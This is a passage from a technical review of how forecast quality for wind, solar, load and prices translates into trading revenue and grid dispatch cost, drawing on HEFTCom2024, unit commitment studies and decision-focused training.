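### Regret and the value of information

Regret is the cost of a decision minus the cost of the best decision in hindsight. An owner who knew the output in advance would have no imbalance, so regret for the wind bid is the imbalance cost. Measuring regret instead of cost never changes the ranking of forecasters, because the cost of the best decision in hindsight is the same for all of them.

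The value of perfect information is the expected cost of the best decision under the forecast, minus the expected cost if the user could learn the outcome before deciding. It is the most that any improvement on a correct forecast could save. The value of the stochastic solution is the expected cost of deciding as if the forecast mean were certain, minus the expected cost of optimising over the same forecast's whole distribution.

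| Forecast, assumed correct | Cost when optimising over the distribution | Cost when acting on the mean | Value of perfect information | Value of the stochastic solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any value from 0 to 100 MWh, one hour | £375 | £500 | £375 | £125 |
| Set A, two hours with battery | £600 | £1,200 | £600 | £600 |
| Set B, two hours with battery | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Each hour is as uncertain under set B as under set A, but with the battery this uncertainty costs nothing, so a sharper forecast would have no value.

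Researchers often calculate the value of the stochastic solution on the forecaster's own scenarios. It cannot be negative there, because the options in the stochastic program include the action that someone who knew only the mean would take. On real outcomes, however, the stochastic solution can do worse than acting on the mean. If the owner optimises over set A when set B is true, she expects to gain £600 over acting on the mean. In fact she pays £600, while acting on the mean would have cost nothing. A study of forecast value therefore has to measure the cost of each decision on outcomes that the forecaster had not seen.

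Percentages need similar care. Pinson and colleagues express a wind farm's revenue as a share of what it would have earned with perfect forecasts. With output anywhere from 0 to 100 MWh and a market price of £60, a farm with perfect forecasts would earn £3,000 an hour on average. Bidding the mean earns 83.3% of that, and bidding the 25% quantile earns 87.5%. The second bid raises the share by about four percentage points and cuts the imbalance cost by a quarter. At a market price of £120, the same saving would raise the share by only two points.

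### When trading profit is not a proper score

Hirsch and Ziel prove that trading a battery on price quantiles can reward forecasters who overstate uncertainty, as described earlier, and also those who understate it. For a chosen α, the trader sets the buying limit at the 1 − α quantile in the hour with the lowest median price, and the selling limit at the α quantile in the hour with the highest. In the version they analyse, the trade goes ahead only if market prices meet both limits.

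Expected profit is the probability that the trade goes ahead times the average profit when it does. Wider forecasts raise that probability but lower the average profit, and the net effect depends on α, the gap between the two prices and how volatile they are. The table gives expected profits per MWh for α = 10%, independent normally distributed prices and no battery losses.

| Standard deviation in the forecast | Mean prices €50 and €100, true standard deviation €10 | Mean prices €90 and €100, true standard deviation €20 |
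|---|---|---|
| Half the true value | €32.1 | €15.1 |
| Correct | €43.7 | €14.4 |
| Double the true value | €49.8 | €10.5 |

The correct forecast earns the second-highest profit in both markets. When the price gap is wide, almost any trade makes money, but a trader using the correct forecast accepts only 81% of trades, while one who doubles the standard deviation accepts 99%. When the gap is narrow and prices are volatile, many trades lose money, and understating the uncertainty helps by screening them out.

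This is consistent with the proof that decision problems yield proper scores, because the proof assumes that the trader chooses the action with the highest expected profit, and the rule does not choose that action. In the first market, a trader who believed the correct forecast would do better to drop the limits and earn €50.

The rule also doesn't account for correlation between the two prices. With α = 40% and a correct forecast, 36% of trades go through if the prices are independent, but only 20% if they are perfectly correlated. Yet a battery owner should welcome this correlation, because it makes the difference between the prices more predictable.

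Hirsch and Ziel then let the trader optimise over price scenarios, but profit is still not a strictly proper scoring rule. For a battery that charges in one hour and discharges in another, the trader needs to know only the cheapest hour and the most expensive hour after it, so a forecast can be badly wrong about the rest of the day and still lead to the same profit. The same forecast may fail with a battery that takes four hours to charge. Because an owner who maximises average profit needs only expected prices, that profit does not measure whether the forecast uncertainty was right.

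Risk-averse trading does use the forecast's uncertainty, but total profit is the wrong way to judge the forecast in that case. Hirsch and Ziel tested seven models on German day-ahead prices from 2019 to 2023, using the forecasts to trade a battery. When the trading strategy maximised average profit, the models with the best statistical scores earned the most. When it maximised average profit over the worst outcomes, with strong risk aversion, the highest total profit went to a model whose CRPS was about 25% worse than the best. Daily profits fell below that model's stated risk limit about 20 percentage points more often than they should have. The model had understated the risk, so the strategy took more risk than the battery's owner wanted and earned more as a result. Hirsch and Ziel recommend reporting proper scores and profits alongside a check of each decision against the owner's actual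 objective, and investigating the forecast wherever these disagree.

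## Evidence from trading wind and solar output

Theory shows when a better forecast should earn a trader more, but the size of the gain depends on the market and on how the trader uses the forecast. *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 competition that measured both forecast quality and revenue for the same teams on the same days.

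The teams forecast and sold the output of a British portfolio of about 3.6 GW, made up of Hornsea 1, a 1.2 GW offshore wind farm, and about 2.4 GW of solar capacity in the east of England. From 20 February to 19 May 2024, teams had until 09:20 UTC each day to submit forecasts and bids for every half-hour of the next day. Each forecast consisted of nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%. The organisers ranked teams by average pinball loss in the forecasting track and by total revenue in the trading track. Sixty-six teams took part and 24 finished. A team could miss up to five days, which the organisers filled with a benchmark forecast.

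Running the competition live exposed teams to events that tests on historical data often leave out. A cable fault had limited the wind farm's exports since January. Teams that forecast wind separately could cap their wind forecasts, while those with one model for total output found it harder to adapt. The benchmark did not account for the fault and performed very badly. On 23 March, the wind farm stopped for seven hours because prices were negative, which no team predicted.

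### The revenue formula

Britain settles imbalances at a single price, whether a producer delivers too much or too little. Let x be the energy sold a day ahead at price π_D, y the energy delivered, and π_S the imbalance price. Revenue for each half-hour was

R = xπ_D + (y − x)(π_S − 0.07(y − x)).

The term with 0.07 represents the portfolio's own effect on the imbalance price. Each MWh of surplus lowers the price by £0.07 per MWh, and each MWh of shortfall raises it by the same amount. The organisers estimated this figure from recent market data. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the best bid in hindsight,

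x = y − (π_S − π_D)/0.14.

For example, suppose the portfolio delivers 400 MWh, the day-ahead price is £60/MWh and the imbalance price is £74/MWh. The best bid is 300 MWh. The surplus of 100 MWh lowers the imbalance price to £67/MWh, so revenue is £24,700, compared with £24,000 for bidding all 400 MWh.

A trader who has to bid before knowing any of these quantities can replace them with their expected values. Because the price effect makes revenue quadratic in the bid, the bid that maximises expected revenue is the expected output minus (the expected price gap / 0.14). The spread of the output forecast does not affect this bid, so a trader who cared only about average revenue needed just the mean, although the forecasting track scored nine quantiles.

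The newsvendor's quantile does not apply in a single-price market. Without the 0.07 term, revenue would be yπ_S + x(π_D − π_S), so the best bid would be full capacity if the trader expected π_D to be higher than π_S, and nothing if lower. An output forecast would then help only if it also helped to predict the price gap.

### Ranks and revenue

| Team | Mean pinball loss | Revenue | Forecasting rank | Trading rank |
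|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | 22.18 MWh | £88.88m | 1 | 1 |
| UI BUD | 23.18 MWh | £88.07m | 2 | 4 |
| Rnt | 24.64 MWh | £88.29m | 3 | 2 |
| GEB | 25.16 MWh | £88.18m | 4 | 3 |
| LSEG Power Team | 25.74 MWh | £85.71m | 6 | 13 |
| sukantabasu | 27.04 MWh | £87.83m | 7 | 5 |
| Ihubex | 29.22 MWh | £87.64m | 12 | 7 |
| Benchmark | 53.58 MWh | £82.23m | – | – |

Better forecasters generally earned more, but the leading traders earned similar amounts, with second and fourth place only £0.22 million apart after three months. Browell and colleagues do not test whether such gaps could be due to luck, but they have published every submission, so others could apply a Diebold–Mariano test to the daily revenues.

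Selling exactly what the portfolio went on to produce would have earned £92.0 million, about £3.1 million more than the winner earned. Knowing the prices as well would have raised revenue to £105.2 million. Perfect price information would thus have added about four times as much revenue as eliminating the winner's remaining forecast error, although no trader could realistically capture all of the gain from knowing prices.

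### What the regression can show

Browell and colleagues fitted a straight line relating revenue to pinball loss. Each extra MWh of loss was associated with £0.18 million less revenue (95% interval £0.11 million to £0.25 million), or about £42 less per half-hour. Extrapolated to zero loss, the line gives revenue of £92.6 million, close to what trading on a perfect output forecast would have earned.

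The slope can be used to estimate roughly how much a better forecast is worth. SVK found that adding a third set of weather forecasts, from Norway's weather service, lowered its pinball loss by 8% on data from 2023. A similar reduction in the competition would have been worth about £350,000.

However, the fit omits all teams with a loss above 31 MWh and excludes LSEG Power Team as an outlier, which leaves only 13 teams. LSEG forecast well but earned much less than teams with similar scores. Including it lowers the slope only slightly, to £0.16 million per MWh, but the 95% interval then runs from a £0.34 million fall in revenue to a £0.02 million rise. The line also explains only 24% of the variation in revenue, down from 75%. The published interval therefore describes teams that also traded competently, and is little guide to what a good forecast is worth to someone who may use it badly.

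The 31 MWh cut-off also excludes exceptions in the other direction. The team ReWind had a pinball loss of 48.80 MWh but earned £87.50 million, slightly more than a team with a loss of 27.65 MWh.

A comparison between teams also can't separate the effect of forecasting skill from that of trading skill. If the best forecasters tended to be the best traders, the slope overstates what a trader would gain by buying a better forecast and changing nothing else. All 13 teams faced the same three months of weather and prices, so the interval does not account for how the slope might vary between seasons.

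The slope also depends on the competition's rules. For a trader who bids optimally, a better output forecast that does not improve the price forecast raises revenue only through the 0.07 term. A smaller portfolio has less effect on the price, so the same percentage improvement would be worth less per MWh produced. In real markets, the price effect is also uncertain and nonlinear. The competition also left out intraday markets, where traders can correct their positions closer to delivery. These corrections would probably reduce the value of a better day-ahead forecast.

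### A biased forecast and a median bidder

UI BUD came second in forecasting even though its reliability diagram showed miscalibration. It consistently forecast too much output, especially at night, which suggests that it overestimated wind power, possibly because of the cable fault. Between 8 am and 8 pm, its pinball loss was the lowest of any team, at 30.60 MWh against SVK's 30.88 MWh. Overnight, SVK's loss was lower, at 13.48 MWh against UI BUD's 15.74 MWh. Good discrimination can outweigh miscalibration in an average score, and daytime skill affected the average more because losses were about twice as high during the day.

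UI BUD earned about £300,000 less than the regression line predicts for its pinball loss, but the bias may explain only a small part of that gap. Over the competition, the team sold 3% more energy than the portfolio produced, or about 11 MWh per half-hour. A constant excess of that size would have cost only about £40,000 through the 0.07 term. It is hard to say how much of the gap came from miscalibration, because the excess was probably larger in some hours than others and the team also changed its bidding strategy partway through.

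Rnt mostly bid its median forecast and still came second in trading. Relative to selling the exact output, a bid gains or loses

(y − x)(π_S − π_D) − 0.07(y − x)².

The first term depends on whether forecast errors coincide with the price gap. When most of the market overestimates wind, a trader who made the same mistake has to buy energy at a high price, while one who made a different mistake may have a surplus to sell. Rnt used an in-house AI weather model and neural networks instead of the tree-based methods of the other leading teams, so its errors may have been less like everyone else's. Pinball loss doesn't measure this advantage because it is calculated without prices.

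The evidence for this explanation is weak. Rnt's imbalance was in the profitable direction in 48.9% of half-hours, about two percentage points more than for other teams that bid their median. The standard error of such a share would be 0.8 points if all 4,320 half-hours were independent, but neighbouring half-hours are far from independent, so the true standard error is larger.

### Gains from strategic bidding

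Three teams, SVK, GEB and Ihubex, each earned over £500,000 more than they would have by bidding their own median forecasts. No other team gained more than about £150,000 over bidding its median. Based on the regression slope, a £500,000 gain corresponds to lowering pinball loss by 2.8 MWh, or more than 10%.

The three teams worked differently:

- SVK calculated the best bid for each past half-hour and trained a model to predict it from output forecasts, the calendar and average prices.
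- GEB forecast the distribution of the price gap and chose the bid with the highest expected revenue.
- Ihubex forecast prices with several models and applied rules of thumb to balance revenue and risk.

Pu, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024* that GEB used the regular pattern of the average price gap over the day instead of training a separate price model. GEB combined this pattern with a single-valued output forecast, which is all the revenue formula requires.

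In *The HEFTCom2024 winning model*, SVK's members Olauson, Viotti and Huss (2026) attribute their trading win mainly to forecast accuracy, though they note that they earned more than the trend among competitors would predict. The competition's figures indicate that strategic bidding played a larger part than this explanation implies. Without the gain of over £500,000 from such bidding, SVK would have earned at most £88.38 million, less than £0.1 million ahead of Rnt.

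Strategic bidding also made revenue more volatile. In the worst 5% of half-hours, SVK lost at least £591 and Ihubex at least £818, compared with £43 for Rnt. But judged by the average loss in those half-hours, SVK and Rnt were about equally risky, at roughly £4,600, and only Ihubex was worse, at £5,518.

### Earlier studies with separate imbalance prices

In older studies, surplus and shortfall had different prices, so the best bid was a quantile. Pinson and colleagues used three sets of forecasts for a Danish wind farm to simulate sales on the Dutch market in 2002. Bidding the best quantile instead of the point forecast raised revenue by 5–6% of what perfect forecasts would have earned, and cut imbalance costs by about a third. Imbalances grew from about 48% to 61% of the energy produced, but most were now in the direction with the lower penalty. The estimated gain is somewhat optimistic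 because the simulated trader knew each quarter's average penalties in advance.

Of the three sets of forecasts, the one with the best calibration and the best overall score also earned the most revenue. The other two earned almost the same, although one was better calibrated and the other had the better score. Three sets are too few to establish a relationship between forecast quality and revenue. Revenue differed less between the sets when the trader bid quantiles than when the trader bid point forecasts, so a better decision rule partly made up for a weaker forecast. In 2007, *Trading Wind Generation From Short-Term Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power* likewise found that information about uncertainty could raise revenue above what accurate point forecasts achieve.

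*Trading wind energy on the basis of probabilistic forecasts* (Zugno, Jónsson and Pinson, 2013) replaced known average penalties with forecast penalties in a simulation of a wind producer in eastern Denmark from March to December 2008. Under the rules there, a producer paid a penalty only if its imbalance made the system's imbalance worse. The best quantile therefore depended on the likely direction of the system's imbalance and could change every hour.

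| Bid | Imbalance cost per MW of capacity | Change in cost | Imbalance, in hours of full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | €4,077 | – | 485 |
| Best quantile | €3,623 | −11% | 1,272 |
| Best quantile, within 20% of the point forecast | €3,108 | −24% | 526 |

Limiting the bid raised average revenue here, although in theory it should lower it, because the price forecasts were imperfect. When they strongly favoured one direction, the formula chose a quantile near 0 or 1, and the producer sold almost nothing or almost full capacity. A wrong price forecast then led to a very large loss. The limit kept the bid closer to expected output, which reduced these losses.

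Zugno and colleagues warn that their gains may be overstated, because they used forecasts of the system's direction made one hour ahead, while real bids were due the day before. Even the 24% cut in imbalance costs raised net revenue by only about 1%.

### Recent studies of wind bidding

*Pooling Probabilistic Forecasts for Cooperative Wind Power Offering*, a 2025 paper on wind producers who combine their forecasts, assumes separate imbalance prices for surplus and shortfall. But several European markets have moved to a single imbalance price, which lets a small producer profit from the gap between the day-ahead and imbalance prices.

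*When and How Should a Power Trader Engage in Arbitrage?* (Heiser, Kazempour and Pourahmadi, 2026) tested a cautious arbitrage strategy for a 7.2 MW wind farm, using market data from western Denmark and from Germany and Luxembourg. A model estimates the probability that the day-ahead price will be higher than the imbalance price. If that probability is neither high nor low enough to give a clear signal, the trader bids the output forecast. Otherwise, a second model is used to set how far the bid moves from the forecast.

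Over 22 test weeks in western Denmark, a wind farm paired with a device that makes hydrogen earned 7% more with this strategy than by always bidding the forecast, but its average result in the worst 5% of hours was 19% worse. The trader departed from the forecast in about 39% of hours and chose the right direction in only half of those. The strategy still earned more because correct choices gained an average of about €213 an hour, while wrong ones lost about €133.

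The 7% gain applies to a wind farm paired with a hydrogen device, not to a wind farm alone. The device can absorb surplus energy, which makes large departures from the forecast less risky. In the simulation, it also ran with perfect knowledge of imbalance prices and wind output under every strategy compared. For the wind farm alone, the weekly gain was rarely above 30%, and in one week in Denmark the strategy eliminated nearly all the profit that bidding the forecast would have earned. Such failures mostly occurred when market conditions had changed from those in the training data.

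Heiser and colleagues also split the hours by the size of the net load forecast error. The strategy's gain was 9.2% in hours with smaller errors and 4.7% in hours with larger ones. This is consistent with better forecasts being worth more, but hours that are hard to forecast may differ in other ways that affect trading.

Such strategies work best for small producers. *Every minute counts* (2026), a study of wind farm control, points to evidence that large wind farms can perform worse when they ignore their own effect on prices. If many small producers followed the same signal, their combined imbalances could also move the price against them.

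### A retailer with wind, solar, load and a battery

The bids so far treated each period separately. In *A deep generative model for probabilistic energy forecasting in power systems*, Dumas, Wehenkel and colleagues (2021) tested whole-day scenarios for an energy retailer with customers, wind and solar output and a battery. They compared normalizing flows with a variational autoencoder and a generative adversarial network, all trained on GEFCom2014 data. A normalizing flow produces scenarios by passing normally distributed random numbers through a chain of invertible functions. Because these functions are invertible, the model has an exact density, so developers can train it on the logarithmic score.

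The retailer chose its day-ahead trades by solving a two-stage stochastic program with 50 scenarios.

| Model | CRPS, wind | CRPS, solar | CRPS, load | Energy score, wind | Energy score, solar | Energy score, load | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 9.07 | 2.35 | 1.51 | 56.7 | 23.1 | 9.2 | €107,000 |
| Autoencoder | 8.80 | 2.60 | 2.74 | 54.8 | 24.7 | 15.1 | €97,000 |
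| Adversarial network | 9.79 | 2.61 | 3.01 | 60.5 | 24.2 | 18.0 | €93,000 |

The profit ranking matches the ranking for load but not for wind, where the autoencoder was best on the CRPS, the energy score and the variogram score. Someone who evaluated only the wind forecasts would have chosen the second most profitable model. The normalizing flow's large advantage for load outweighed its small disadvantage for wind. If wind, solar and load are assumed to be of similar size in the portfolio, their CRPS values can be added up. The totals are 12.9, 14.1 and 15.4, which ranks the models in the same order as the profits.

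The retailer earned the most with the normalizing flow, even though that model's scenarios showed almost no correlation between hours on the wind day that Dumas and colleagues illustrate, while the other two models' scenarios were partly correlated. Correlation between hours should in theory matter to a battery owner, but Dumas and colleagues think the retailer's decisions relied mainly on the average of the scenarios. The profits are therefore weak evidence of how well the models captured dependence between hours.

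The test is also smaller than its 1,500 simulated days suggest, because they combine only 50 actual days with 30 pairs of wind and solar sites. All of them use the Belgian day-ahead prices of 6 February 2020. The normalizing flow was the most profitable model on 39% of the simulated days, compared with the 33% expected if the three models were equally good. With only 50 independent days, the standard error of that share would be about seven percentage points. A retailer with perfect foresight would have earned €300,000, more than twice the profit from any of the three models. Dumas and colleagues give no profit for a retailer using point forecasts or random historical days, so their results rank the three models but do not measure how much probabilistic forecasts added.

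## Evidence from grid operation and storage

A forecast error costs a trader money through the imbalance price, and a grid operator through the power plants it runs. If too few plants are on when the wind drops, the operator has to start expensive ones or cut off customers. If too many are on, it pays for plants it doesn't need. The operator decides a day ahead which plants to switch on in each hour. This decision, called unit commitment, depends on the whole course of the day. Stochastic unit commitment chooses the schedule with the lowest average cost over a set of scenarios.

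### Statistical checks and unit commitment cost

Solving a stochastic program for every day of a long test takes a lot of computation. Sari and Ryan (2017), in *Reliability of Wind Power Scenarios and Stochastic Unit Commitment Cost*, therefore looked for quick statistical checks that could predict which scenario sets would lead to high operating costs. Their simulation, detailed in Sari's dissertation, covered four weeks, one from each season between October 2012 and July 2013. It used wind data from the Bonneville Power Administration, load data from New England and 20 power plants. For each day, the program used 27 wind scenarios to choose which plants to run, and the simulation then ran those plants against the wind that actually occurred.

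Sari compared four scenario sets. Two of them divide the forecast distribution into three parts and represent each part by its mean. The wide set makes the cuts at 10% and 90%, and the narrow set at 33% and 66%. If the forecast distribution is normal, the lowest value is 1.8 standard deviations below the mean in the wide set and 1.1 in the narrow set. Output falls below that value 4% of the time with the wide set and 14% with the narrow set. The other two sets use quantile regression with a Gaussian copula, one of them with revised tails.

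In the table, the ramp score is the Brier score for a drop of at least 20% within an hour. Shortage and excess are percentages of the optimal generation for the day, and the shortages are added up over all 28 days.

| Scenario set | Rank histogram | Ramp score | Total shortage | Largest daily excess | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Fairly flat | 0.0015 | 0.005% | 3.2% | Lowest |
| Quantile regression, revised tails | Flatter than the original | 0.0018 | 0.31% | 288% | Second |
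| Quantile regression, original | Hump | 0.0023 | 1.62% | 245% | Third |
| Narrow | Too many low ranks | 0.0015 | 4.67% | 0.8% | Highest |

The narrow set was the most expensive, even though it had the best energy score in Sari's statistical comparison. The histogram of mass transportation distances showed its fault. The hump for the original quantile-regression set indicates a mixture of very smooth and very jagged scenarios. The program switched on so many plants to cover the jagged scenarios that the plants' minimum output exceeded demand.

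The ramp score did not expose the narrow set, which tied for the best score. Such steep drops are rare, so a set that rarely contains one still scores well. But the ramp score ranked the other three sets in the same order as cost did. Sari and Ryan suggest using the rank histogram to rule out sets with clear faults, then the ramp score to rank the rest.

The evidence for this procedure is limited to four sets and 28 days, and Sari and Ryan derived the procedure from the same results. The histogram rules out the narrow set and the original quantile-regression set, which leaves two, and choosing between those at random would pick the cheaper one half the time.

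The cost ranking also depends on the penalties, which were $1 million per kWh of shortage and $10,000 per kWh of excess. Without the penalties, both quantile-regression sets cost more than the other two, so the narrow set was the most expensive only because of the shortage penalty. An operator who could buy emergency power from a neighbour at a moderate price might rank the sets differently.

Sari later revised the checks to account more directly for the decision problem. The revised checks compare how each scenario affects the solution of the stochastic program, rather than comparing scenarios with observed wind, without solving the full program every day.

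### Spread, skewness and heavy tails

Lowery and O'Malley (2012), in *Impact of Wind Forecast Error Statistics Upon Unit Commitment*, examined which features of the error distribution matter most for unit commitment. They built a tool that generates wind scenarios whose forecast errors have a chosen variance, skewness (how lopsided the errors are) and kurtosis (how heavy their tails are). They then fed these scenarios into a stochastic unit commitment model that revised its plan as new forecasts arrived.

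Lowery and O'Malley found that including the variance in the scenarios had a larger effect than including any other single feature. System cost was lowest when the scenarios had the right variance, skewness and kurtosis together. Getting these statistics wrong had similar effects. They caution that the results need to be confirmed on other power systems.

A simple reserve calculation shows why the variance of net-load errors would matter more than their kurtosis. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 100 MW. To have enough upward reserve 99% of the time, an operator needs 233 MW if the errors follow a normal distribution and 277 MW if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. For 90% coverage, it needs 128 MW under the normal distribution but only 114 MW under the Laplace. Doubling the standard deviation doubles all four figures. Kurtosis has a smaller effect,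 and whether it raises or lowers the reserve requirement depends on the coverage the operator wants.

### The value of dependence between zones

Sari's scenario sets differed in their hourly distributions as well as in their dependence, so the costs cannot show how much dependence alone is worth. Manoharan designed a test to isolate it, using public data for nine zones in central and western Europe. The test has four steps:

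1. Forecast each zone's renewable output for the next hour by repeating its latest value.
2. Draw 20 past hours and add the errors from each of them to the forecasts. Errors from the same hour stay together, so the 20 scenarios keep the real dependence between zones.
3. Make a second set by shuffling the errors separately within each zone. Every zone keeps exactly the same 20 values, but the dependence between zones is gone.
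4. Choose the output of the conventional plants with each set, then calculate the cost for the renewable output that actually occurred.

Manoharan decided in advance that saving less than 1% of dispatch cost would not matter in practice. Across ten configurations, using the real dependence saved at most 0.64%, and only with three times today's renewable output and forecast errors inflated eightfold. With errors of realistic size, the saving stayed below 0.5%. Seven of the ten savings were statistically distinguishable from zero, but they varied widely when runs were repeated with different random draws. Three runs of one configuration gave savings of 0.06%, 0.39% and 0.52%.

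In Manoharan's most extreme configuration, the gain fell from 0.64% with 20 scenarios to 0.47% with 50, 0.34% with 100 and 0.21% with 200. The gain was therefore probably not limited by having too few scenarios to represent dependence between the nine zones.

Modelling the dependence between zones incorrectly can also be worse than ignoring it. A Gaussian copula performed as well as the real dependence at realistic error sizes, but with errors eight times as large, it raised the cost by 0.90% compared with treating the zones as independent. Manoharan tentatively attributes this to the copula underestimating how often extreme shortfalls occur in several zones at once.

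Dependence between zones can affect this kind of dispatch only through the lines that connect them. Without lines, each zone would cover its own errors, the total cost would be the sum of the zones' costs, and the marginal distributions would be enough. In the baseline case, the lines linking Germany with France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Poland were at their limits in nearly every hour, which restricted how much zones could cover each other's errors. However, changing the line limits produced no clear trend in the gain, so congestion is not a full explanation.

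The forecasts were made only one hour ahead. Manoharan puts typical correlations between zones' errors at about 0.1 to 0.3. A day-ahead forecast that misplaces a storm would probably cause larger errors, more strongly correlated between neighbouring zones. The gains are percentages of the total dispatch cost, most of which is presumably fuel that the operator would have to buy even with perfect forecasts. The gains would be larger as a share of the cost that better forecasts could avoid.

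### A better energy score at the same cost

Manoharan also used the four German grid zones to test whether a better energy score lowers dispatch cost. The energy score improved by 12%, from 4.41 to 3.87, but the average cost varied by less than 0.1%, between 792.6 and 793.3 in the simulation's own units, and did not consistently rise or fall.

Every model in this comparison was trained to minimise cost plus a weight times the energy score, with weights from 0 to 1. Because the cost was about 793 and the energy score about 4, cost dominated the training even at the highest weight. The experiment therefore shows that models already trained on cost can become more accurate without raising that cost, but not that a 12% improvement in an ordinary forecaster would be worthless. Manoharan also ran the experiment only once for each weight and describes it as exploratory.

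### Joint forecasts in a network with reserves

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit from forecasting sites jointly in *Decision-Focused Scenario Generation and Selection for Efficient and Robust Grid Dispatch*. They used a standard 14-node test network with customers at 11 nodes, and load data from different zones of a city in southern China. A day ahead, the operator sets the plants' output and buys reserves. In real time, it can adjust the plants only within those reserves. The operator plans for the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the scenarios, an approach called distributionally robust optimisation.

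The researchers trained three kinds of generative model, either separately for each node or jointly for all 11. One was a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data step by step. They trained each model first on accuracy and then on operating cost. For the cost-trained versions, the table gives the average over three ways of training a program to select scenarios. Costs are in thousands of dollars, and the operating cost with perfect forecasts would have been 311.3.

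| Model | Separate, trained on accuracy | Joint, trained on accuracy | Separate, trained on cost | Joint, trained on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 374.7 | 355.7 | 371.4 | 349.5 |
| Adversarial network | 372.5 | 354.6 | 371.2 | 352.1 |
| Diffusion model | 367.4 | 360.9 | 366.4 | 354.6 |

When models were trained for accuracy, using joint forecasts instead of separate ones reduced costs by 5.1%, 4.8% and 1.8%. For the autoencoder, this removed 30% of the extra cost relative to perfect forecasts. Manoharan credits joint forecasting in this study with savings of only 0.34 to 1.66 percentage points. Those figures match how much more cost-based training saved with joint forecasts than with separate ones, not the full cost difference between joint and separate forecasts.

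Zhou and colleagues report that training the joint models on cost saved a further 0.80% to 2.02% of the cost with perfect forecasts. The savings are 0.7% to 1.7% of the cost with the accuracy-trained models. In this study, joint forecasting therefore saved more than cost-based training, the reverse of Manoharan's finding.

Manoharan objects that Zhou and colleagues did not hold the marginal distributions fixed, so some of the saving may come from better forecasts for individual nodes rather than from modelling dependence. For individual nodes, the joint models were about as accurate as the separate ones, and sometimes slightly better. But Zhou and colleagues measured pinball loss only from the 10% to the 90% quantile, so they could have missed differences in the tails, where shortages arise.

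Differences in how strongly forecast errors are correlated between sites may explain much of the disagreement. Drawing scenarios for each site independently understates the uncertainty in their total. For nine equal zones with error correlations of 0.2, it understates the standard deviation of the total by 38%, and for eleven equal nodes with correlations of 0.8, which is plausible for parts of one city, by 67%. Operators can partly compensate by trusting the scenarios less. When Zhou and colleagues optimised against a wider range of distributions, the cost of using separate forecasts fell but stayed above the cost of using joint forecasts.

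Reducing the number of scenarios with K-medoids, a common method that keeps the most typical ones, resulted in higher costs than random selection for all eight forecasting methods tested. A likely reason is that typical scenarios leave out the extremes that reserves are meant to cover.

### Hours that depend on each other

Neither study shows how much modelling dependence is worth for storage or full unit commitment, because neither varied the dependence between hours. Manoharan's main test covers a single hour. An extension to four hours added a limit on how fast plants can change their output, and the largest gain fell from 0.64% to 0.41%, but both sets of scenarios treated the hours as independent. In Zhou and colleagues' test, every scenario covers a whole day at each node, whether the nodes are forecast jointly or separately. Their model also has no storage and does not decide which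 plants to switch on.

Dependence between hours should matter most for decisions about storage and start-ups. Beykirch and colleagues showed that storage can require the full joint distribution over time, and that start-up costs require at least the joint distribution of adjacent hours. In the two-hour example with a battery, acting on the wrong dependence cost the wind farm's owner £600 even though every hourly distribution was right.

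Manoharan's shuffle could provide a direct test. An evaluator would shuffle the scenarios separately within each hour, which preserves the hourly distributions, and then schedule a battery or a set of power plants with the original scenarios and again with the shuffled ones. Manoharan left out unit commitment partly because on/off decisions remove the gradients needed for cost-based training and make each problem take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to solve. The shuffle test doesn't need gradients, so the extra computation is the only obstacle.

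### How decision-focused training works

Decision-focused training fits a forecasting model to minimise the cost of the resulting decisions instead of a statistical score. In the simplest case, the wind farm owner's bid, the imbalance cost is proportional to the pinball loss at one quantile, so training on cost is the same as training on that pinball loss. In larger problems, no ready-made score matches the cost, so training has to include the optimisation that chooses the decisions.

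Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty*, did this for a small local grid at the Politecnico di Milano. It has 23.5 kW of solar panels, a battery with 35 kWh of usable capacity, and chargers for electric cars. The operator fixes the battery schedule a day ahead. In real time, it can only trade with the main grid, waste solar power or leave customers without supply, which costs €4 per kWh. Training repeats these steps:

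1. A neural network forecasts load or solar output for the 96 quarter-hours of the next day.
2. An optimiser chooses the battery schedule that would be cheapest if the forecast were correct.
3. A second optimiser applies that schedule to the actual load and solar output and calculates the cost C.
4. The program works out how the cost would change if each of the network's parameters θ changed slightly, and adjusts the parameters to lower it.

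The fourth step uses the chain rule. If z is the forecast and P the battery schedule, then

∂C/∂θ = (∂C/∂P) × (∂P/∂z) × (∂z/∂θ).

The middle term is difficult to compute because P is the solution of an optimisation problem and has no explicit formula. The program obtains this term by differentiating the conditions that any optimal solution must satisfy. The researchers first trained the network on squared error because starting from random values produces unstable gradients.

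They compared cost-based training with squared-error training over 64 test days, for two sizes of grid connection.

| | 40 kW, squared error | 40 kW, cost | 18 kW, squared error | 18 kW, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average load error | 1.95 kW | 2.41 kW | 1.95 kW | 2.10 kW |
| Average solar error | 0.47 kW | 0.50 kW | 0.47 kW | 0.74 kW |
| Unserved energy | 20.4 kWh | 0 | 279.4 kWh | 33.5 kWh |
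| Operating cost | €1,887 | €1,815 | €2,859 | €1,984 |

The cost-trained forecasts had larger errors but lowered costs by 3.8% with the larger connection and by 30.6% with the smaller one. Cost-based training led them to overestimate load at critical times, so the battery held more energy when the grid connection could not supply enough. With the larger connection, this training was cheaper on only 37.5% of days, but it avoided some very expensive ones.

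The savings depend on the penalty of €4 per kWh of unserved energy. With the smaller connection, cost-based training avoided 246 kWh of unserved energy, worth €983 in penalties, but other costs rose by a combined €108, so the total saving was €875. If the schedules stayed the same, the advantage would disappear at a penalty of about €0.44 per kWh.

The comparison also doesn't show that decision-focused training beats a good probabilistic forecast. A model trained on squared error predicts the mean, and the optimiser is run as if that mean were certain. This leads to poor decisions when shortages cost much more than surpluses, as it did for the wind farm owner. A stochastic program with well-calibrated scenarios might have achieved some or all of the microgrid's saving, but Saleptsis and colleagues did not test one.

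### The gain in European dispatch

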